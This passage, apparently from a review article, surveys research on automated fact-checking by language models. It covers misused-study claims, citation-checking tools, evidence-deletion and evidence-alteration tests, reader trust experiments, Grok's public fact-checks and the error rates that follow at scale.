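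| GPT-3.5 | 1.6% | 38.9% | 47.3% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.3% | 44.4% | 68.7% | 80.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 23.8% | 29.7% | 58.7% |

Evidence made every model more likely to call both true and false claims true. For GPT-4, the difference between true and false claims shrank from 46 points to 28. Only Llama 2 became better at telling them apart.

People cite a study because part of it seems to support them, so the passages most relevant to the claim are also the most likely to mislead. The chloroquine study, for example, does report a large fall in infection. The facts that undermine the argument look like routine laboratory details, and a model needs background knowledge to see why they matter. A model may also give up a correct belief when a document seems to contradict it. Developers usually want models to defer to documents in this way, since documents can be newer than the training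 data.

The rise from 3.6% to 27.4% probably overstates the harm, though, because the two prompts differed in more than the evidence. Without evidence, the instructions were to judge the claim's truth "to the best of your knowledge" and explain thoroughly. With evidence, they were to judge whether the claim was correct "based on the study" and give only a verdict. The 3.6% may also partly reflect remembered fact-checks, which wouldn't exist for a new claim. The 27.4% is still a failure, because the question was about the study, and the study didn't support the claim.

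Newer models make the same mistake. In 2026, Ghafoor and colleagues repeated the test on the 84 false claims, using either the selected passages or the full study as evidence. GPT-5 labeled 7.5% of the claims correct without evidence and 16–21% with it. The share rose from 5% to 20–31% for Qwen3-32B and from 13% to 27–49% for Claude Opus 4.7. Developers have since released stronger models.

The ranges are wide partly because the results depended on the prompt's wording. When GPT-5 had the full study, detailed fact-checking instructions raised its share of "incorrect" verdicts from 33% to 75%. Most of the increase came from claims it had previously labelled "not enough information", while the share it called correct fell only from 21% to 16%. The same instructions raised the share of false claims that Claude Opus 4.7 called correct from 32% to 39%. Claude also gave the same verdict on each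 claim in all three runs, so asking again wouldn't have exposed its errors.

Ghafoor and colleagues tested no true claims, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 became better at spotting misused studies or the instructions just made it more likely to answer "incorrect".

### False alarms on true claims

A system could avoid some of these errors by looking for fallacies before giving a verdict. Glockner and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5. They changed the prompt to allow the answer "No Fallacy", and to require it if the only fallacies were minor. The models still found fallacies in 85% to 99% of the false claims and 78% to 99% of the true ones. Two of the three models flagged true claims more often than false ones.

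Bayes' rule shows how little such a flag is worth. Suppose a detector flags 90% of false claims and 88% of true ones, and a claim is as likely to be false as true before the check. After a flag:

P(false | flag) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.88) = 0.506

The probability that the claim is false has risen from 50% to about 51%. GPT-3.5 actually flagged 85.3% of false claims and 92.3% of true ones, so at those rates a flag would lower the probability from 50% to 48%.

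A model finds fallacies everywhere because any one-sentence claim leaves out most of the study behind it, and every study has limits. There is always some gap between the claim and the study, and the difficult part is deciding whether it is large enough to matter.

The comparison is rough because the true claims came from other datasets and had one passage each, while the false claims had several. Glockner and colleagues also didn't run this test on GPT-4. Current models may do much better on it, but a high detection rate on false claims isn't evidence that they do.

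A usable detector needs a low false alarm rate, and how low depends on where it is used. If half of the claims it checks are false, it must flag false claims nine times as often as true ones, for example 90% against 10%, for a flagged claim to have a 90% chance of being false. If only one claim in ten is false, as might happen when scanning every post that links to a study, it must flag false claims 81 times as often to reach the same 90%. A detector that catches 90% of the false claims could then flag only about 1% of the true ones.

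A good test of a detector would pair faithful and distorted claims about the same study. The detector should accept "Chloroquine reduced infection with the SARS virus in monkey cells" and flag "Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19." Both claims would come with the same passages, so a detector couldn't score well by relying on the topic or the length of the text. The test should also require the detector to state the assumption behind each flag, since a person can judge an assumption much more easily than a flag with no explanation.

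### Tools that check any citation

Researchers misreport each other's work too, and several tools now check whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it, which is a narrower question than whether the sentence is true. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a check that found errors in 25% of 250 citations in journals such as Nature and Science. In eight psychology journals, 81.2% of 3,347 citations were accurate.

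AI-written text also makes claims that its cited sources do not support. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which 50% to 90% of responses from seven language models were not fully supported by their sources. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements lacked support.

Haan (2025), in *SemanticCite*, describes an open-source checker that works in four steps:

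1. A language model strips the citation down to a claim by removing the authors, the year and any reference marks. If a sentence credits Smith and colleagues with finding that exercise cuts cardiovascular risk by 30%, only the statement about exercise and risk remains.
2. The program cuts the cited paper into pieces of up to 512 characters. It retrieves 15 that are close to the claim in meaning and 15 that share its words.
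3. Another model ranks these pieces and keeps the best three.
4. A language model labels the claim "supported", "partially supported", "unsupported" or "uncertain", and explains its choice with excerpts.

The "partially supported" label is useful because many bad citations contain a true finding. In one of Haan's examples, a statement that exercise "guarantees" a 50% reduction in disease risk cites a source that reports a reduction of up to 50% in some studies.

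The best version gave the expected label for about 66% of 112 test citations. GPT-4.1 had assigned those labels, and no human expert checked them, so the score measures agreement with another model. MissciPlus also makes it easy to see that the model assigning the label may miss a limitation that the researchers mention several pages later, because it receives only three pieces of the paper, roughly 250 words in total, chosen for their closeness to the claim.

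*RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) avoids that selection by giving the whole cited paper to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The tool is meant for peer reviewers, the scientists who assess papers before publication. It finds every citation in a manuscript, tries to download the sources and labels each one. In tests, its top three passages included one that annotators had marked as evidence for 98% of the claims checked against abstracts, but for only 68% of those checked against full papers.

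On eight real manuscripts, the tool gave the same label as a human annotator 71% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the tool answered "partially supported" where the annotator had chosen "supported", which is a milder form of the false alarms on true claims. Most of the citations were sound and there was only one annotator, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tool catches bad citations.

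Huang and colleagues' results suggest that real errors are much harder to catch than the ones in common benchmarks. On SciFact, the best language model they prompted scored an F1 of 0.86 on contradicted claims. On 222 citations from real journals, no language model scored above 0.25 on the errors, even after training for the task. If 15% of those citations were wrong, a program that flagged all 222 would score 0.26. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Huang and colleagues counted slight inaccuracies as errors, which makes the task harder.

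GPT-5.6 Terra had a smaller gap. When Mocan and colleagues gave it the right evidence, it correctly labelled 91% of SciFact claims but only 72% of citations from a biomedical collection with subtler errors, such as oversimplification. In a related comparison on 100 of those citations, accuracy fell from 73% to 64% when the model received passages retrieved by the software instead of those chosen by the annotators.

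Benchmarks can also be easier than their makers intended. The *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (2026), which covers a competition in checking claims in scientific papers, reports that entrants exploited the way the dataset paired its items and scored lower without that information. The organisers plan to add cited papers as evidence in a later round.

### When the paper is behind a paywall

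All these tools need the text of the source. Mocan and colleagues obtained full papers for 57.6% of 992 references. The share was 86% in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine, where misused studies can do the most harm. MissciPlus left out Missci arguments whose source text was unavailable. Some people who tried RefVerifier reported that it had downloaded only the free first pages of a paper and then answered "not supported", even though the missing pages might have supported the claim.

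In *BibAgent*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check citations of paywalled sources. Their program collects what later, freely available papers say about the source, groups the statements and takes a weighted vote on whether they fit the citation. It abstains if there are too few statements or they conflict. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that BibAgent's accuracy is near-perfect when the source is available and 66% to 80% when it is behind a paywall. The wrong citations in that benchmark may be easier to spot than human errors because a language model wrote them, although experts checked them.

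The vote also works only if later researchers read the source correctly. Mocan and colleagues describe Greenberg's study of 242 papers on muscle damage, in which an unfounded claim gained authority because researchers kept citing it without any underlying data. A vote among such papers would confirm the error. A vote is also no use for a study published last week, because nobody has cited it yet.

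### Checking a cited source step by step

Li and colleagues first check whether the cited source can be traced, then whether it is valid evidence, then whether the citation reports its content faithfully, and only then whether the claim overstates the source's scope or strength. Combined with the lessons of MissciPlus, this order gives a procedure that a person or a program could follow to check a claim like the one about hydroxychloroquine.

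1. Find the source and confirm that it is the work the claimant means. Record whether the full text is available. If it isn't, a missing detail counts for nothing.
2. Check whether a journal has retracted the study, and whether it reports original results or only summarises other people's.
3. Find the passage the claim rests on and restate the finding with all its conditions: chloroquine reduced infection with SARS-CoV-1 in monkey cells. If the study contains no such finding, the citation fails here.
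4. Compare the finding with the claim, item by item: the treatment, the disease, who or what received it, the outcome and the degree of certainty. Read the methods and the limitations in full, even if a search for the claim's wording didn't return them.
5. For each difference, write down what a reader would have to assume to get past it. Ask whether that assumption would matter to somebody acting on the claim.
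6. Run the same check on a faithful summary of the study. If the checker objects to that as well, its objection to the claim carries little weight.
7. State whether the study supports the claim, supports part of it or doesn't support it, and quote the passages that decide the matter.

The steps so far require only the study, since the question is whether it supports the claim. Checking whether the claim is true requires outside evidence. Even a careful reading of the chloroquine paper can't establish whether hydroxychloroquine works in patients. The assumptions from the fifth step are the best guide to what to search for next, in this case trials of hydroxychloroquine in people with COVID-19.

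A checker also needs outside evidence when the claim does follow from the study, because the study may be wrong or later work may contradict it. In early 2020 there were no large trials. A checker should have answered then that the cited study didn't support the claim and that there was not enough information to say whether the drug worked.

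## How far people can rely on a verdict

If an automated fact-checker is right about nine claims in ten, a person who asks about one claim still doesn't know whether that verdict is right, because accuracy is an average over many claims. Trustworthiness depends instead on whether a user can tell when a particular verdict deserves belief. Even a fairly inaccurate system could be trustworthy in this sense if it showed clearly which of its verdicts were weak.

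### What fact-checkers asked for

*Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) drew on interviews that Full Fact held with fact-checkers from 24 organisations. Most of the fact-checkers didn't expect to use verdict-giving software in the foreseeable future. A fact-checking organisation depends on its readers' trust, and publishing a wrong verdict could seriously damage its reputation. Nakov and colleagues thought such software might be more useful as an internal tool that shows a fact-checker the evidence, the reasoning and a proposed conclusion.

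For *Show Me the Work*, Greta Warren, Irina Shklovski and Isabelle Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents in mid-2024. Several had seen tools that attach a percentage to each verdict, and one asked what the difference between 65% and 74% was supposed to mean. Another would trust a verdict less with an unexplained "70%" than with no score, but would welcome a warning that the verdict was uncertain because the data came from a scientist with several retracted papers.

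Taken together, the two papers suggest that a verdict should come with:

- **The claim and the date.** A statement about infection rates can be wrong this week and right next week.
- **The search.** One journalist wanted a tool to report, for example, that it had gone through a person's last 12 months of tweets and narrowed them down with certain keywords.
- **The deciding evidence.** This means the exact passage or second of video, a link to it, and a reason to trust the source.
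- **The steps from evidence to verdict.** Other people should be able to repeat them. Some fact-checkers avoid paid tools because their readers couldn't use them to repeat the check.
- **The reasons for any doubt**, in words.
- **What is missing.** A fact-checker can then ask an official or an expert for it.
- **What the developers trained the system on**, especially which languages. A Nigerian journalist said that most AI tools couldn't understand his accent.

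The fact-checkers disagreed about whether an explanation has to describe what the tool did. Three wanted one they could easily pass on to readers, even if it didn't match how the tool worked. Another worried that the tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". That worry is reasonable, because a language model's explanation can include everything on this list without accurately describing how the model reached its verdict.

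### Deleting the evidence

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' verdicts depend on the evidence they cite. A model received a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and returned a verdict and the sentences that justified it. A program then deleted those sentences and queried the model again, up to four times. Every claim in the test had a definite verdict, so a model that relies on the text should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone.

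Llama 3 8B, for example, correctly confirmed that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. When the program deleted the supporting sentence, the model kept its verdict and cited an unrelated sentence instead.

The table shows results on FEVER. In the last two columns, lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy with the full text | Share of that accuracy left after one deletion | After four deletions |
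|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary extra training | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deletions | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The two trained versions of Llama are almost equally accurate on FEVER, but only one of them needs the evidence to reach a verdict. Ordinary training used claims with their evidence, all of them supported or refuted, so the model presumably learned never to abstain. For the other version, Deng and colleagues added a copy of each training example with the evidence deleted and "not enough information" as the right answer. On a set of climate claims, this version was right 75% of the time, compared with 84% after ordinary training.

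The figures after one deletion make the models look worse than they are. A Wikipedia page may state the same fact twice, so a model can keep its verdict and cite a second sentence that supports it. This is much less likely after four deletions.

FEVER's claims are also about well-known subjects, and models have memorized facts about them. On the scientific claims in SciFact, GPT-4o-mini kept only 1% of its accuracy after four deletions. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Llama model with ordinary training kept 85% on SciFact.

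Deng and colleagues didn't test any of the strongest current models. But anyone who can control which documents a system uses can run the same test on it by deleting the passages it cites and asking again.

### Altering the evidence

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested fact-checking LLMs on damaged evidence. The test used 190 claims in each of four languages. The evidence for each claim was a fact-checking article without the sentences that gave away the verdict. A program then deleted sentences, replaced them with unrelated ones, or changed details in the sentences closest to the claim. Only "refuted" counted as a correct answer.

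With intact English articles, Llama 3.1 8B was right 80% of the time. Misleading edits cut accuracy to 22% at the milder of two settings and 17% at the harsher one. Deleting the most relevant sentences at the milder setting only cut it to 56%.

The only two fact-checkers in the test, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, are small models from 2024. Shah used two larger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, only to grade the explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how well larger models cope with altered evidence. False documents can mislead larger models too, as Zhu and colleagues found when they planted some for research agents.

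Grades fell much less than accuracy. The average grade DeepSeek R1 gave Llama's English answers fell from 19 out of 25 to 15.5 under the harsher misleading edits. Shah takes this as a sign that automated grading may miss much of the damage. But the graders were asked to judge how well the model used the evidence it had, and three of their five criteria were about bias. A model that carefully follows a doctored article may deserve a decent grade for its reasoning, even though its verdict is wrong.

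The two experiments reward opposite behaviour. A model whose verdict depends entirely on the text does well in Deng and colleagues' test, but it will also accept a forged text. To do well on both, a system has to abstain when its evidence disappears and look for independent confirmation when it has only one source. Shah's models each had one article and nothing to compare it with.

Language made a large difference even with intact articles. Llama was right about 25% of the Greek claims and 18% of the Romanian ones. Translating the Greek claims into English raised its accuracy on them to 64%. A user who sees only the system's English score would trust its Greek verdicts far too much.

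### What readers do with a verdict

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some saw only the headlines, while others also saw fact-checks written by people or by ChatGPT 3.5. The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones they believe.

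Human fact-checks raised discernment between true and false headlines by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks had no significant effect on average, though the estimated change was a 4.5-point fall. ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It called four true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13.

ChatGPT's verdicts did clear harm in two cases. People's belief in true headlines fell by 13 points when ChatGPT labeled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when its verdict was uncertain.

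A newer experiment with a much better model had a more positive result. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, question a chatbot about each one, and rate them again. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 with web search. The table gives the average change in trust in each study.

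| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |

The chatbots were right 80% to 91% of the time, so on average they helped. Based on the first study's figures, and leaving aside "unverifiable" answers, a chatbot raises average trust in true headlines if it is right about slightly more than half of them, whereas ChatGPT 3.5 had been right about 15% of them.

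A chatbot's wrong verdict on a true headline swayed people about as much as a correct one did. Although participants could see the sources and ask unlimited questions, most apparently couldn't tell when the chatbot was wrong. One chatbot used left-leaning news sites and the other right-leaning ones, but this made little difference to how much people followed their verdicts.

These results may not carry over to new claims. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and the chatbots had instructions to cite such sites where possible, so they probably reached many of their correct verdicts by matching headlines to existing fact-checks. Also, no group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so it is unclear how much the ratings would have changed anyway.

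Explanations don't necessarily protect readers from wrong verdicts. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 291 people saw six headlines in simulated social media posts. Labels attributed some fact-checks to an AI system and others to people. Participants trusted both equally, but they thought AI was better at spotting suspicious wording and people were better at combining evidence from several sources.

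They also preferred some explanation to none, but that doesn't show that an explanation helped them recognise a bad verdict. *Show Me the Work* cites an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system when it was wrong.

### Grok as a public fact-checker

Users of the social network X can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025. *Fact-check?* gives figures from a later version of their paper, in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

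If professionals disagree about two posts in five, no system can agree with all of them on many more than three in five, so Grok wasn't necessarily wrong about 42% of the posts. But it may still have been worse than a professional. Two fact-checkers might agree on the facts and disagree about whether to call a post false or misleading, while Grok might have the facts wrong.

Grok made plain factual errors during the Israel-Iran war in June 2025. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, which had more than 6.8 million views. In one reply, Grok rejected the uploader's claim that the video was real. In others, according to Al-Monitor (2025), it placed the invented airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok and Perplexity both confirmed a false story that China had sent military cargo planes to Iran.

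X has replaced that version of Grok since, but breaking news is still hard for any system.

The argument for Grok is that hardly anyone else answers these questions. Volunteers on X also write Community Notes, which appear under a post only if enough other contributors rate them helpful. *Fact-check?* covers 29,294 posts that users asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Only 3.3% of these posts displayed a note, and the typical note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Grok typically answered in 59 seconds.

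Grok can also confirm that a post is accurate, which X's rules don't allow a displayed Community Note to do. Of the posts Grok labelled true or false, it labelled 51.4% true. X has let AI programs propose notes since 2025, but people still rate those notes before they appear, so they can't be as fast as Grok.

Most of Grok's answers would not meet the requirements on the fact-checkers' list. Only 30.4% named or linked to a source, and another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that few people other than the one who asked usually saw the reply. This limits both the good and the harm the answers do.

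### How errors grow with volume

A platform could check every claim automatically and label those it judges false. Suppose it checks 100,000 claims a day with a system that flags 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, which is close to the accuracy of the better chatbots in He, Horne and Nevo's studies.

| Share of claims that are false | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Flags that are right |
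|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 9,800 | 16% |

The system is 90% accurate in every row. The first row resembles the posts people ask Grok about, if Grok's own verdicts are a fair guide. In the last row, which may be closer to posts as a whole, five out of six flags are wrong. For 90% of the flags in that row to be right, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 490 true claims.

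Most fact-checking organisations are far too small to have people review all the flags. At 15 minutes each, the 11,600 flags in the last row would take 2,900 hours to review, which is about 360 people each working an eight-hour day.

The errors aren't independent either. He, Horne and Nevo found that the chatbots they tested nearly always gave the same verdict on a headline, regardless of who asked. A system that is wrong about a popular claim will therefore mislead almost everyone who asks about it. Different human fact-checkers would make different mistakes, and some of them would probably notice the error.

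### Who should give the verdict

The main reasons to give verdicts directly to the public are speed and coverage. S. Shyam Sundar, who led the Penn State research, would prefer people and AI to work together but thinks some fact-checking will have to be fully automatic because people can't keep up. Still, a fast wrong answer may be worse than none. Public verdicts make most sense when a reader has asked for one, direct evidence exists, and the answer links to the passage that settles the question. They are hardest to justify for labelling everything on a platform or for checking claims that are only an hour old.

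A system can also gather evidence for a professional and leave the verdict to them. Warren and colleagues recommend this over full automation. If the software makes a mistake, it wastes a fact-checker's time but doesn't publish a false accusation. There is some evidence that people and software do better together. In *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, a language model alone judged 71% of the newer claims correctly. People who used a model with web search judged 77% to 87% of them correctly, depending on their education.

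What the software leaves out can still mislead a professional. If it finds ten articles that repeat a rumour but misses the satire site where the rumour started, the fact-checker has to know to keep looking. The software may also save less time than it seems to. *Show Me the Work* cites an earlier test in which journalists judged that only 58% of the evidence a tool retrieved was relevant. The fact-checkers in the interviews were happier with tools that suggest claims to check, because a bad suggestion does little harm.

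The third possibility is to explain what is wrong with a claim's reasoning and let the reader decide, as Glockner and colleagues propose for misused studies. For the hydroxychloroquine claim, the system would list the differences between the study and the claim and quote the passages that show them. The system wouldn't need counter-evidence, and a reader could check the explanation against the quotations in a couple of minutes.

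The main objection is that models also find flaws in true claims, and a reader may take "this argument is weak" to mean "this is false". Leaving the verdict open can also mislead readers. ChatGPT's uncertainty made people more likely to believe false headlines, while in one of He, Horne and Nevo's studies the answer "unverifiable" lowered trust in true ones. None of these experiments tested how readers respond when a flaw is explained without a verdict, and somebody should test that before a platform relies on this approach.

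A developer can use different designs for different claims. If a transcript shows that a governor answered questions about the coronavirus, the system can tell the public and link to the line in the transcript. If the refutation depends on a probable connection to a source, as it did with the sharks, a person should check that connection before anyone publishes a verdict.
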